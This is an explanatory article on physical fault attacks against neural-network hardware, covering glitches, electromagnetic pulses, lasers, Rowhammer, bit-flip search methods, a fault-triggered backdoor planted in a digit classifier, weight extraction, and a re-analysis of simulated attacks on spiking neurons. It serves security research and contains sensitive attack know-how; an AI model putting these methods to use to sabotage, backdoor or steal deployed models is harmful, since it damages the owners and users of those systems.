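# White-box and black-box hardware attacks on neural networks, and what reverse engineering a chip's layout makes possible

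## What is a hardware fault attack on a neural network?

A hardware fault attack physically disturbs a working chip on purpose, so that it computes something other than what its program or circuit prescribes. The attacker may briefly drop the supply voltage or shine a laser on one spot of the silicon, and then exploit the wrong result. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the field, traces the literature back to work on accidental faults, starting with a 1975 paper on cosmic rays upsetting circuits in satellites. Deliberate faults became a security problem in 1997, when Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that faults could break an implementation of the RSA cipher (Breier and Hou, 2022, *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*). Neural networks became a target about two decades later. *DeepLaser* (2018), an early practical laser attack on a neural network, cites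 only one predecessor, a software simulation.

On a chip, a trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for using them. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A fault can affect a weight, an activation or the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Suppose an attacker has a small battery-powered device on a bench, and the device runs a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) attacked a nearly identical setup in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. Their network classified digits from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller. Every version of the network read more than 97% of the test digits correctly when left undisturbed.

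### Where a trained network sits

A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip. Its flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, holds the program and the frozen weights, while its working memory (RAM) holds the current activations. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on such devices, describes the flash as written once, at deployment. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) reports that popular microcontrollers have 512 kilobytes to 1 megabyte of flash, so developers often cap a model at 250 to 500 kilobytes. The processor works through the network one instruction after another, so an attacker can choose when to disturb the chip as well as where. The same disturbance has different effects during the first layer and during the last.

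Digital accelerators are chips designed for neural-network arithmetic, with many multiplying units working in parallel. The networks they run are usually too big to fit on the chip. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on these devices, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain that a separate memory chip (DRAM) holds the weights, and buffers on the accelerator hold the part in use. This gives an attacker two extra targets, the memory chip and the wires that connect it to the accelerator. The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a small commercial accelerator that plugs into a USB port and receives its model from the host computer. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) list sixteen vector processors and an on-chip memory for activations among its parts, but the chip's floorplan is not public, so outsiders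 do not know where these parts are on the silicon.

A memristor crossbar does away with the separation of memory and arithmetic. It is a grid of wires with a memristor, a device of adjustable conductance, at each crossing. *Running Conventional Automatic Speech Recognition on Memristor Hardware* (2025) gives the principle: the inputs arrive as voltages V on the horizontal lines, each memristor passes a current equal to its conductance G times the voltage, and every vertical line collects the sum,

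I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ.

That sum is the multiply-and-add step of a network layer, carried out by the physics of the circuit. Conductances cannot be negative, so to represent negative weights, designers commonly store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two memristors, as *LASANA* (2025) describes. Disturbing a memristor therefore disturbs both a stored weight and the multiplication that uses it.

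The fourth kind of hardware, the analog spiking chip, often also contains a crossbar, surrounded by electronic neurons that communicate in pulses. *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (2025) presents a fabricated chip in which a 128 by 24 array of memristors holds the weights, and the neurons, drivers and controllers are made of ordinary transistors. On such a chip, the weights, neurons and drivers are separate circuits in different places.

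### The parts of a spiking neuron

A spiking neuron adds up incoming pulses and emits a pulse of its own when the total is high enough. *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a digit classifier made of such neurons, including the parts that matter for an attacker. The system converts the image of a digit into trains of pulses. A current driver turns each pulse into a small, fixed-size pulse of current, which charges the neuron's membrane, a capacitor, and raises its voltage slightly. When the voltage reaches the membrane threshold, the neuron fires and the membrane resets.

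If leakage is negligible, the number of pulses a neuron needs to fire is roughly its threshold divided by the step each pulse adds. Halving the step doubles that number, while halving the threshold halves it. A spiking network carries information in the timing and number of pulses, so either change corrupts that information even though the weights are unchanged.

In the circuits that Nagarajan and colleagues simulated, lowering the supply voltage weakens the driver's pulses, which delays firing, but also lowers the neuron's threshold, which hastens it. An attacker who could reach only the drivers, or only the neurons, would cause only one of these effects. All of these results come from circuit and software simulation. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed the literature up to June 2026, found that direct fault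 attacks on fabricated brain-inspired chips remain limited.

### Ways to inject a fault

**Voltage and clock glitches.** In a digital chip, signals must settle to their new values within each clock cycle. A dip in the supply voltage slows the circuits down, and a shortened clock cycle leaves them less time. Either way, a storage element can capture a value before it is ready. Liu and colleagues treat the two methods as one because experiments found the resulting faults identical. On a microcontroller, the usual symptom is a skipped instruction or corrupted data. A voltage glitch affects everything on the same supply, so the attacker controls when it happens but has little control over where. Breier and Hou note that clock glitches do not work on devices that generate their own clock internally.

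An attack can succeed by disturbing only a processor's timing. Hommes and colleagues describe a clock-glitch attack by Fukuda and others on softmax, the last step of many classifiers, which divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of all the exponentials. A program loop computes that sum. The glitch made the processor leave the loop after the first class, so the sum contained only that class's exponential. Dividing that exponential by itself gave the first class a probability of one, while the other outputs stayed at zero, so the device put every input into class 0.

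In an electromagnetic pulse attack, a small coil near the chip emits a brief magnetic pulse that induces currents in the wiring beneath it. The pulse affects a region roughly as large as the coil's tip. Kučerák and colleagues tested this on the Neural Compute Stick's chip, which is about 8 millimetres on a side, using 1-millimetre coils for finer positioning and a 4-millimetre coil to disturb a substantial part of the silicon at once. They caution that nobody fully understands how such a pulse produces a wrong bit in any commercial chip.

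**Lasers** are the most precise of the common methods. Their focused light frees electric charge in silicon, and the resulting current can switch a nearby transistor. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes how a laser aimed at a microcontroller's flash memory forces single bits to 1 as the processor reads them, without changing the stored data. Moving the spot along one axis selects one bit after another. The digit classifier would compute with a wrong weight, but someone who later read out the flash would find every weight intact.

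**Rowhammer** is a fault attack carried out in software. A program reads certain rows of a DRAM chip so often that neighbouring rows lose charge and bits in them flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) brought the attack to graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the world's neural-network computation. It found only eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, but one well-placed flip cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports far more flips, 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, and a takeover of a machine even with the memory's error correction switched on. The digit classifier is safe from Rowhammer because its microcontroller has no DRAM and keeps the network in flash and on-chip RAM.

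Researchers also sort attacks by what they do to the chip's package. In 2001 they commonly distinguished non-invasive attacks, which leave the package closed, from invasive attacks, which open it and cut through the protective layer over the circuits to touch the wires. In *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, Skorobogatov proposed a middle class of attacks that open the package but leave the protective layer intact. Recovering a chip's layout by removing and photographing its layers is an invasive attack.

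| Method | How local | Must the package come off? | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Everything on the same supply or clock | No | Non-invasive |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A region about the size of the coil's tip | Not with a standard plastic package | Non-invasive |
| Laser | Down to a single bit | Yes | Semi-invasive |
| Rowhammer | Memory rows beside the ones being read | No, and no physical contact | Outside the scheme (software) |
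| Probing or altering wires | A single wire | Yes, with part of the protective layer | Invasive |

Sources disagree on how to classify electromagnetic fault injection. Skorobogatov counted electromagnetic fields among the semi-invasive tools, which require opening the chip's package, whereas Breier and Hou say that one of the method's main advantages over the laser is that the package can stay closed. Recent experiments support Breier and Hou. Kučerák and colleagues removed the stick's plastic casing but left the chip's package on, and Hommes and colleagues opened a chip only to check that their pulses were hitting the silicon.

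The more local the method, the more it matters where the attacker aims it. The hardware meanings of the borrowed terms white-box and black-box come from this difference. Nagarajan and colleagues call a laser attack on the current drivers white-box because the attacker must know where the drivers are, and a change to the whole system's supply voltage black-box because the attacker doesn't need to know this.

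### What the attacker wants

The easiest aim is to make the network perform worse. Even that can fail, because networks tolerate a good deal of random noise. Lee and colleagues contrast neural networks with ciphers, where one wrong bit in a key spoils everything that follows, and conclude that an attacker must work out which faults would do the most damage. Flipping 10 to 20 well-chosen bits reduces a network with integer weights to guessing, but choosing them requires complete knowledge of the model, down to the individual weights.

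The damage from a flipped bit depends on the weight's number format. An 8-bit integer weight runs from −128 to 127, so one flipped bit can move it by 128 steps at most. A 32-bit floating-point weight stores an exponent, so one flipped bit can change it far more. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5, for example, turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, tested the difference by firing electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers. A single injection almost wiped out the accuracy of the floating-point versions, mainly because damaged exponents turned weights into values that the computer no longer treats as numbers. The contrast was largest for VGG-11, a relatively big network, whose 8-bit version still classified about 70% of images correctly. The digit classifier's weights are also 8-bit, which should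 help it, but a small network has less redundancy to absorb the damage.

Forcing a network to give a particular wrong answer is much harder than causing just any error. The glitch on softmax, for example, produces class 0 regardless of which class the attacker wants. Hommes and colleagues tabulate 17 earlier entries for physical attacks on neural networks, of which 15 aimed at misclassification and two at extracting the model. None could force an arbitrary input into a class of the attacker's choosing, although two clock-glitch attacks gave some control over which class was affected. Their own attack can force a chosen class, but someone with access to the model before deployment must first plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network answer 7 whenever one particular byte inside it takes the value 127. Ordinary digits don't trigger the rule. A well-timed pulse sets the byte to 127,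 and the network then answers 7 more than 99% of the time.

Attackers can also use faults to steal a network's weights, because comparing the correct output with the faulty one reveals something about the weights that produced both. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, simulated a laser on a memristor crossbar and inferred the stored weights with up to 99.7% accuracy. Noise and device variation in a real crossbar may make the weights harder to infer than in this circuit simulation.

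Some attackers only want the device to stop. Kučerák and colleagues used pulses to make the Neural Compute Stick hang until they cycled its power. A less obvious failure may be worse in practice. At the sensitive spots, 18% to 31% of single pulses left the stick running with accuracy below 5% until someone reloaded the model.

### Adversarial inputs and side channels

Fault injection is easy to confuse with the use of adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network misreads them. The chip still computes correctly on an adversarial input, and the weakness lies in what the network learned. In a fault attack, the image of the digit can be unaltered, in which case defences that look for suspicious inputs will not detect the attack. This is why Hommes and colleagues placed the trigger for their backdoor inside the network.

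A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as power use or radiation, that leaks information. A side-channel attacker only measures this trace, whereas a fault attacker interferes with the computation. Lee and colleagues describe studies that recovered the silhouette of a handwritten digit from the power an accelerator drew while processing a neural network's first layer. Either kind of attack can steal a model, and someone with the device on a bench can do both. Hommes and colleagues assume an attacker who reads the chip's emissions to decide when to fire the pulse that causes the fault.

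## What do "white-box" and "black-box" mean when the target is a chip?

The two terms come from research on adversarial inputs, where they describe how much an attacker knows about a model. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture (its layers and how they connect) and its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers who attack chips sometimes use the terms differently. In the white-box laser attack of Nagarajan and colleagues, for example, the attacker knows where the current drivers are, which can't be learned from the network's weights alone.

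### How the terms reached hardware attacks

The terms entered this field through attacks on a network's stored numbers. In 2018, *DeepLaser* used "white box" for a software simulation that Yannan Liu and others had published the year before. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) then applied the definitions used for adversarial inputs to bit flips in memory. It classed its own attack as white-box because the attack needs the network's weights and the gradients, which measure how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in each weight.

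Rakin and colleagues' attack searches for the most damaging bits. In each layer, it ranks the bits by gradient, flips the top one, records how much the error grows and flips it back. After trying every layer, it makes the most damaging of these flips and starts again. Thirteen flips among the 93 million weight bits of ResNet-18, an image classifier, cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. An attacker without the weights could not run this search, because the effect of a flip depends on the bit's current value and on the rest of the network. The white-box attacker still has no training data or correct labels, only a batch of sample images, so the search pushes the network away from its own original answers.

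Rakin and colleagues needed the weights because they were attacking a network that stores them as integers, which limits the damage from any one bit flip. For networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Terminal Brain Damage* that 40% to 50% of the parameters contain a bit that, flipped alone, reduces accuracy by more than a tenth. An attacker who can keep flipping bits in such a network can do serious harm without knowing anything about it.

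Hong and colleagues also separated what attackers know from what they can do. They called an attacker who can flip a chosen bit "surgical" and one who cannot control where a flip lands "blind." They counted knowing where the parameters sit in memory as part of white-box knowledge. A surgical attacker with that knowledge can choose how much damage to do, from minor to catastrophic, or make the network misread one particular input. A blind attacker gains almost nothing from it because they cannot aim. Knowing the chip's layout should likewise help an attacker with a laser but add little for one using a voltage glitch.

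Later work on bit flips tried to reduce the information an attacker needs. *DeepHammer* (2020) still gave the attacker the architecture, the weights and one batch of test data, but it proposed a "semi-black box" version as future work, in which the attacker would train a substitute network on the target's answers, work out the flips on the substitute and transfer them to the target. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) uses the same label. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack on large language models that needs no weights, gradients or data, and calls it "gray-box". *TFL* (2026), which also targets language models, still assumes an attacker with both the architecture and the parameters, as most earlier bit-flip work did.

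CoarseHammer, an attack that Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, needs no search for individual bits. It targets the few small groups of numbers that a network with 8-bit weights still keeps at higher precision, such as the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. In a version of ResNet-18, one random flip in these groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one random flip among the 8-bit numbers typically did not lower it. The attacker can identify the sensitive groups from the architecture alone and does not need to choose particular bits within them. These groups also remain valid targets after further training of the model, which would make a list of individually chosen bits out of date.

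CoarseHammer requires detailed knowledge of the memory and of the software around the model, but not of the weights. The attacker has to recover the memory chip's undocumented mapping from addresses to physical rows and test which cells can flip. The attacker also has to learn the order in which the victim's program loads its data, by running a dummy network with the same architecture and random weights.

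### Two kinds of architecture

In their introduction, Nagarajan and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with complete knowledge of the spiking network's architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who does not know the architecture, the parameters or the training data. These definitions are close to the machine-learning ones, but they apply a different test to their own attacks.

They study five attacks. The first is the white-box attack on the current drivers, whose location, they suggest, invasive reverse engineering could provide. The next three disturb one or both of the network's two main layers of neurons, and get the same label because the attacker must find those layers on the chip. The fifth is the black-box one, the change to the whole system's supply voltage. (They are not quite consistent: one passage lists the fifth attack among the white-box ones, while the next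 passage and the conclusion call it black-box.)

The meaning of "white-box" may have shifted partly because "architecture" has two senses. To a machine-learning researcher it means the plan of the network, and to a hardware designer it can mean the organisation of the circuits. The plan of this network is simple, with 100 neurons in each of the two layers. An attacker who knew the complete plan but not the chip's layout would count as white-box under the definition in the introduction, yet could not aim a laser at the drivers. None of the five attacks uses the network's weights.

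The meaning of "black-box" also changed. In machine learning, a black-box attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker in the fifth attack may know just as little about the model but has far more access to the machine, including control of its power supply.

The ambiguity persists in later writing. Sorrentino and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware, summarise this work by saying that power disturbances can sharply reduce accuracy "even without access to training data or internal architecture". This is true of the supply-voltage attack, but it is true of the laser attacks only if "architecture" means the design of the network, because the attacker must know how the circuits are arranged.

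The survey defines the terms on a single scale of how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including source code and implementation details. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example the hardware specifications but not the model's parameters. A black-box attacker relies only on input-output behaviour. The scale has no obvious place for an attacker who has the parameters but not the hardware specifications, which is a common situation when open models run on proprietary chips.

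The choice of tool also doesn't determine whether an attack is white-box or black-box. *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* (2020) describes a laser attack on a security chip that protects the secret in a Bitcoin wallet. The chip had a public datasheet, but its implementation and firmware were proprietary, which is why the title includes "black-box". Nagarajan and colleagues also use a laser in their white-box attacks.

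### Four separate requirements

It is clearer to ask separately whether an attack requires knowledge of the model, of the chip's layout, and of timing and implementation, and whether it requires physical access with the right equipment.

Model knowledge covers the architecture, the weights and the training data, and an attack may need only some of these, as CoarseHammer does. The attacker often doesn't have to extract this knowledge. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which proposes a defence against bit flips, assumes that a victim may run a popular open-source model, in which case the attacker has the architecture and weights from the start.

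Layout knowledge means knowing where on the silicon a given circuit lies. Many experimenters know only a spot where they can cause faults. The microcontroller in *DeepLaser* measured 3 by 3 millimetres, and the laser had an effect only in an area of about 50 by 70 micrometres, roughly 1/2,600 of the surface. A map of successful shots shows where to aim but does not identify the circuit underneath.

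Timing can be just as demanding. One instruction on that microcontroller takes 62.5 nanoseconds, and some of the activation functions (the step that turns a neuron's sum into its output) ran for more than 2,000 instructions. To silence a neuron, the team had to make the processor skip one particular jump. They timed the laser with a signal that they had programmed the device to emit. An attacker in the field would need a substitute, perhaps a side channel. For one activation function, the instruction to skip also differed between compiler versions, so even someone with the weights and the source code could not be sure which instruction to hit. *ObfusBFA* lists the software framework, libraries and compiler settings as a separate item of attacker knowledge. Hommes and colleagues point out that published clock-glitch attacks on networks in FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure,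 require even more, since they assume that the attacker has the hardware design and can modify the internal clock.

Physical access ranges from none, in Rowhammer, to an opened package under a laser. *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* (Potluri and Koushanfar, 2024), a survey of ways to steal models from hardware, lists the attacker's resources separately from the attacker's knowledge. These resources include probes, oscilloscopes, and access to a chip's built-in test circuitry, which an outside testing company might have. The survey uses black-, grey- and white-box only for access to the model. It leaves out white-box access, which makes sense for theft, since an attacker with the full architecture and parameters has nothing left to steal.

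An attack can require one kind of knowledge without requiring the others. Kučerák and colleagues ran standard image classifiers on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, so they knew the models, but they had no floorplan of the chip and found its sensitive spots by scanning. They fired a second before or after the start of a run, with an uncertainty of milliseconds, which was too coarse to target a particular layer. Hommes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the same stick, *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Bhasin, Jap and colleagues, 2025), as a black-box attack.

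Conversely, an attacker may know the chip but not the model. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a simulated attack by Wu and others in which a malicious supplier adds a hidden circuit to an analog accelerator. The circuit switches off selected converters at the neurons' outputs, and the resulting changes in power use reveal more than 90% of the weights. Other attackers may need neither the layout nor the model. In the comparison by Abumandour and colleagues, an attack called FrameFlip requires no architecture, weights or test data because it corrupts code in a shared software library, though it must flip one exact bit of that code.

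The table sorts six attacks by what each relied on. Three of them, the two by Nagarajan and colleagues and the one by Rahman and Burleson, have been demonstrated only in simulation.

| Attack | Its own label | Model knowledge | Layout knowledge | Timing and implementation | Access and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser on current drivers (Nagarajan and colleagues) | White-box | None | Location of the drivers | Not specified | Laser at the chip |
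| Supply voltage of the whole system (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Black-box | None | None | Not specified | Control of the power supply |
| Laser on activation functions (*DeepLaser*) | None | Inner structure assumed unknown | No layout, but a small sensitive spot | A single instruction, timed by a signal from the device | Laser, opened package |
| Laser swept across a memristor crossbar (Rahman and Burleson) | None | None; the attacker wants the weights | Not specified | Not specified | Laser, and a way to read the column currents |
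| Pulse that triggers a backdoor (Hommes and colleagues) | None | Full, with the chance to alter the model | None; scanning finds the spot | A particular operation, timed by profiling and side channels | Coil near the chip, and a second board to practise on |
| CoarseHammer (Abumandour and colleagues) | "Data-independent" | Architecture only | None for the processor; row mapping of the memory chip | Order in which the program loads its data | A program on the same machine, no physical contact |

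In the hardware sense, an attack is white-box if it requires knowledge of the chip's layout and black-box if it requires no knowledge of the chip's internals. The backdoor attack and *DeepLaser* are neither, because they don't require the layout but the attacker must know what the processor is doing at a given moment. The backdoor attacker knows more about the model than any other attacker in the table, but that doesn't make the attack white-box in this sense. The two labels fit the spiking-network attacks well because those differ mainly in whether the attacker has to aim at a particular part of the chip.

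Several table cells are marked "not specified". Sorrentino and colleagues criticise the same omission across the field, writing that device-level studies often report variability, noise or robustness without defining the attacker's knowledge, access or objective. Rahman and Burleson specify some of this. Their attacker can read the currents leaving the crossbar's columns but cannot control the inputs to its rows, and uses a beam of 1 to 50 micrometres because targeting single memristors would be impractical. They do not explain how the attacker finds the crossbar on the die or reads currents that normally stay inside the chip. Nagarajan and colleagues modelled the attack on the drivers by changing a fixed parameter of the simulated network, but did not state how long a real laser would have to sustain the disturbance.

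## What did knowing the location add when spiking neurons were attacked?

Nagarajan and colleagues tried white-box and black-box attacks on the same network, so the two can be compared directly. In the published results, knowing where the circuits were added little, because changing the whole chip's supply voltage did about as much damage as the most effective of the four targeted attacks. But the team simulated the circuits and the network separately, and the way they carried the effects from one simulation to the other makes some of the results doubtful.

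### How the supply voltage changes the driver

The driver is a current mirror, a circuit in which two matched transistors share a control voltage and therefore pass the same current. A resistor sets the current through one transistor, and the other supplies the same current to the neuron. A third transistor switches the current on whenever a pulse arrives. The team simulated this circuit with transistor models for a 65-nanometre manufacturing process. At the normal supply voltage of 1 V, each pulse delivers 200 nanoamperes (nA) for 25 nanoseconds. The current falls to 136 nA at 0.8 V and rises to 264 nA at 1.2 V, so a 20% change in voltage changes the current by 32%.

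The current changes more than the voltage because the resistor gets only part of the supply. The transistor in series with it takes a nearly constant share, V0, and the current depends on what is left:

I = (VDD − V0) / R.

Two of the simulated points are enough to find R and V0. The current rises by 64 nA between 0.8 V and 1 V, so R is 0.2 V divided by 64 nA, or 3.125 megohms. At 1 V the current is 200 nA, so the voltage across the resistor is 0.625 V, which leaves 0.375 V for V0. The third point tests these values. At 1.2 V the formula gives (1.2 − 0.375) V / 3.125 megohms = 264 nA, which matches the simulation. If an attacker lowers the supply from 1 V to 0.8 V, the full 0.2 V comes out of the resistor's 0.625 V, so the current falls by 32%.

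The effect on a neuron follows from how much each pulse charges the membrane. The simpler of the study's two neuron designs, called the Axon Hillock circuit, has a membrane capacitor of 1 picofarad. One normal pulse raises its voltage by

ΔV = I × t / C = 200 nA × 25 ns / 1 pF = 5 mV.

The threshold is 0.5 V, so the neuron needs about 100 pulses to fire. At the study's rate of 40 million pulses a second, that takes 2.5 microseconds. The table shows the same calculation for the weaker and stronger pulses, with the threshold still at 0.5 V, and compares the results with the circuit simulation.

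| Driver's supply | Current | Step per pulse | Pulses needed | Calculated time to fire | Simulated time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 V | 136 nA | 3.4 mV | 147 | 47% longer | 53.7% longer |
| 1 V | 200 nA | 5 mV | 100 | Normal | Normal |
| 1.2 V | 264 nA | 6.6 mV | 76 | 24% shorter | 24.7% shorter |

The calculation ignores leakage. A weakly driven membrane charges more slowly and so has more time to leak, which probably explains why the simulated delay at 0.8 V is longer than the calculated one. The calculation also omits a second 1-picofarad capacitor, which connects the neuron's output back to the membrane and takes some of the charge. Including it would raise all three pulse counts by the same factor, so the percentages would not change.

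The other neuron design reacts much less to the same change. It has a larger membrane capacitor (10 picofarads) and an amplifier that compares the membrane voltage with a separate threshold voltage. Weaker pulses delay its firing by 14.5%, and stronger ones speed it up by 6.7%. One likely reason is that this neuron stays off after each spike until another capacitor has discharged, and that recovery time does not depend on the driver. An attacker who found the drivers would shift the timing of one design almost four times as much as the other.

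### How it changes the threshold

In the Axon Hillock circuit, the membrane feeds a pair of inverters, which switch when their input passes roughly half the supply voltage. Lowering the supply to 0.8 V therefore lowers the threshold by 17.91%, and raising it to 1.2 V raises the threshold by 16.76%. These shifts are slightly smaller than the 20% change in supply because the switching point also depends on transistor properties that don't change with the supply. In the other design, two resistors derive the threshold from the supply, and the shift is about the same, from −18.01% to +17.14%.

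When the team held the pulses at 200 nA and changed only the neuron's supply voltage, the Axon Hillock neuron fired 17.91% sooner at 0.8 V and 16.76% later at 1.2 V. The threshold moved by exactly the same percentages, as expected when every pulse raises the neuron's voltage by the same amount.

On a chip with a single supply, the threshold and the pulse size change together, and their effects partly cancel. At 0.8 V, the threshold drops to about 0.41 V and each pulse adds 3.4 mV, so the neuron needs about 121 pulses to fire instead of 100. At 1.2 V, it needs about 88. For a single neuron, then, the location of the attack does matter. Lowering the whole chip's supply by 20% delays firing by roughly 21%, lowering only the driver's supply delays it by 47% or more, and lowering only the neuron's supply makes it fire sooner.

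An attacker may be able to separate the two effects without a laser. Nagarajan and colleagues also consider chips whose drivers and neurons are in separate power domains, each with its own supply voltage. On such a chip, the attacker could lower one supply and leave the other alone. This requires knowing which supply feeds which circuits, but not where the circuits are on the silicon.

### The five attacks on the network

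To find out how such changes affect digit recognition, the team used BindsNET, a Python library for simulating spiking networks. The library offers a set of common neuron types and does not let users define neurons by their own differential equations (Hazan, Saunders and colleagues, 2018, *BindsNET*). The team therefore could not put its circuits into the network directly, so it imitated the attacks by changing parameters of BindsNET's neurons.

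The network follows a design from *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (Diehl and Cook, 2015). An input layer turns each of an image's 784 pixels into a train of pulses, with more frequent pulses for brighter pixels. All these pulses go to every neuron in an excitatory layer. Each excitatory neuron triggers one neuron in an inhibitory layer, and that neuron suppresses all the other excitatory neurons. The excitatory neurons that respond first therefore suppress the rest, and during training different neurons come to specialise in different digits. Training adjusts the connections from the pixels according to the relative timing of pulses, a rule known as spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Diehl and Cook's version uses labels only after training, to match each excitatory neuron with the digit it responds to most strongly.

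Nagarajan and colleagues trained their network, which had 100 neurons in each layer, on 1,000 MNIST images, showing each image once. Without an attack, it reached 75.92% accuracy. Diehl and Cook reached 82.9% with the same number of excitatory neurons and 40,000 training images.

The next table gives the worst result for each attack. The team varied a parameter called theta to represent weaker or stronger pulses from the drivers. They shifted the neurons' thresholds for the attacks on the layers, and changed both theta and the thresholds for the whole-chip attack.

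| What the attacker disturbs | Must the attacker find it on the chip? | Worst reported loss | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current drivers | Yes | 1.5% | 74.8% |
| Excitatory layer | Yes | 7.32% | 70.4% |
| Inhibitory layer | Yes | 84.52% | 11.8% |
| Both layers | Yes | 85.65% | 10.9% |
| Supply of the whole system | No | 84.93% | 11.4% |

The last column is calculated from the reported losses. The 85.65% loss must be relative to the original accuracy, because subtracting 85.65 percentage points from 75.92% would give a negative accuracy. The remaining accuracy is therefore 75.92% × (1 − 0.8565) = 10.9%. The two small losses are assumed to be relative too.

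The best aimed attack and the whole-chip attack both reduced the network's accuracy to little more than the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Their results differ by half a percentage point, but if the team measured accuracy on 1,000 images, random variation alone would move a result near 11% by about one percentage point. Finding the circuits therefore added nothing measurable for an attacker who only wants the network to fail.

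The attack on the drivers was the weakest of the five, although it is the one for which Nagarajan and colleagues suggest reverse engineering the chip. Accuracy stayed within 2% of normal for every value of theta they tried. An attacker could have reduced accuracy far more by lowering the supply voltage, which doesn't require knowing the layout.

The effects of partial attacks on a layer varied more. The team shifted the thresholds of from none to all of a layer's neurons, to represent a laser that reaches only some of them. In the excitatory layer, accuracy stayed at or above normal when fewer than 90% of the neurons were affected. In the inhibitory layer, it fell below normal at every fraction for three of the four threshold changes tested. An attacker who has only a laser would therefore benefit from knowing which layer is which, although manipulating the supply voltage is an easier way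 to do the same damage.

### What the simulated threshold attack changed

These comparisons assume that the software attacks represent what happens in the circuits. For the threshold attacks, there is good reason to doubt it.

In the circuit, the membrane starts near 0 V and climbs to a threshold of 0.5 V, so lowering the threshold by 20% shortens the climb by 20%. BindsNET's neurons use the negative voltages customary in biology. A copy of this network's code on the site mlcodepatterns, dated April 2019, gives the default values. An inhibitory neuron rests at −60 mV and fires at −40 mV, a climb of 20 mV. Changing the −40 mV threshold by 20% moves it by 8 mV, which is 40% of the climb. An excitatory neuron rests at −65 mV and fires at −52 mV, so a 20% change moves its threshold by 10.4 mV, or 80% of the climb. The same percentage change therefore disturbs the software neurons much more than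 the circuit.

The inhibitory neurons are especially vulnerable to a shift of this kind. By default, one pulse from an excitatory neuron raises its inhibitory partner by 22.5 mV from rest, to −37.5 mV. This is just over the 20 mV rise required, so the inhibitory neuron fires once and then resets to −45 mV. It behaves normally only if its threshold lies between these two voltages. If the threshold is above −37.5 mV, a single pulse no longer makes the neuron fire. If it is below −45 mV, the neuron is still above its threshold after resetting, so it fires again without any input.

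A "20% reduction" of a negative threshold could mean −32 mV or −48 mV, so the table shows changes in both directions.

| Inhibitory threshold | Size of change | Response to one pulse |
|---|---|---|
| −32 mV | 20% | Does not fire |
| −36 mV | 10% | Does not fire |
| −40 mV | None | Fires once |
| −44 mV | 10% | Fires once |
| −48 mV | 20% | Keeps firing |

Either failure would ruin the competition between the excitatory neurons. Diehl and Cook note that inhibition has no influence if it is too weak, and that if it is too strong, the first neuron to win prevents the others from firing. An inhibitory layer that hardly fires causes the first problem, and one that never stops firing causes the second.

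Two of the published results fit this explanation. If the four threshold changes were 10% and 20% in each direction, three of them would break the inhibitory layer, which matches the three of four cases where accuracy fell. Nagarajan and colleagues also simulated a more robust neuron, whose threshold shifts by only 5.23% at 0.8 V, and reported an accuracy loss of just 3.49%. A 5.23% shift moves the inhibitory threshold to about −37.9 mV or −42.1 mV, and at either value one pulse still triggers one spike.

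The small margin between 22.5 mV and 20 mV explains the near-total loss better than the paper's own account, which is that the network cannot recover from damage to the inhibitory layer because it is the last one before the output. In Diehl and Cook's design, the answer comes from the excitatory neurons, and the inhibitory neurons connect only back to them. The simulated circuit has no such small margin, since its neuron adds up about 100 pulses before firing and would still need about 82 if the threshold fell by 18%.

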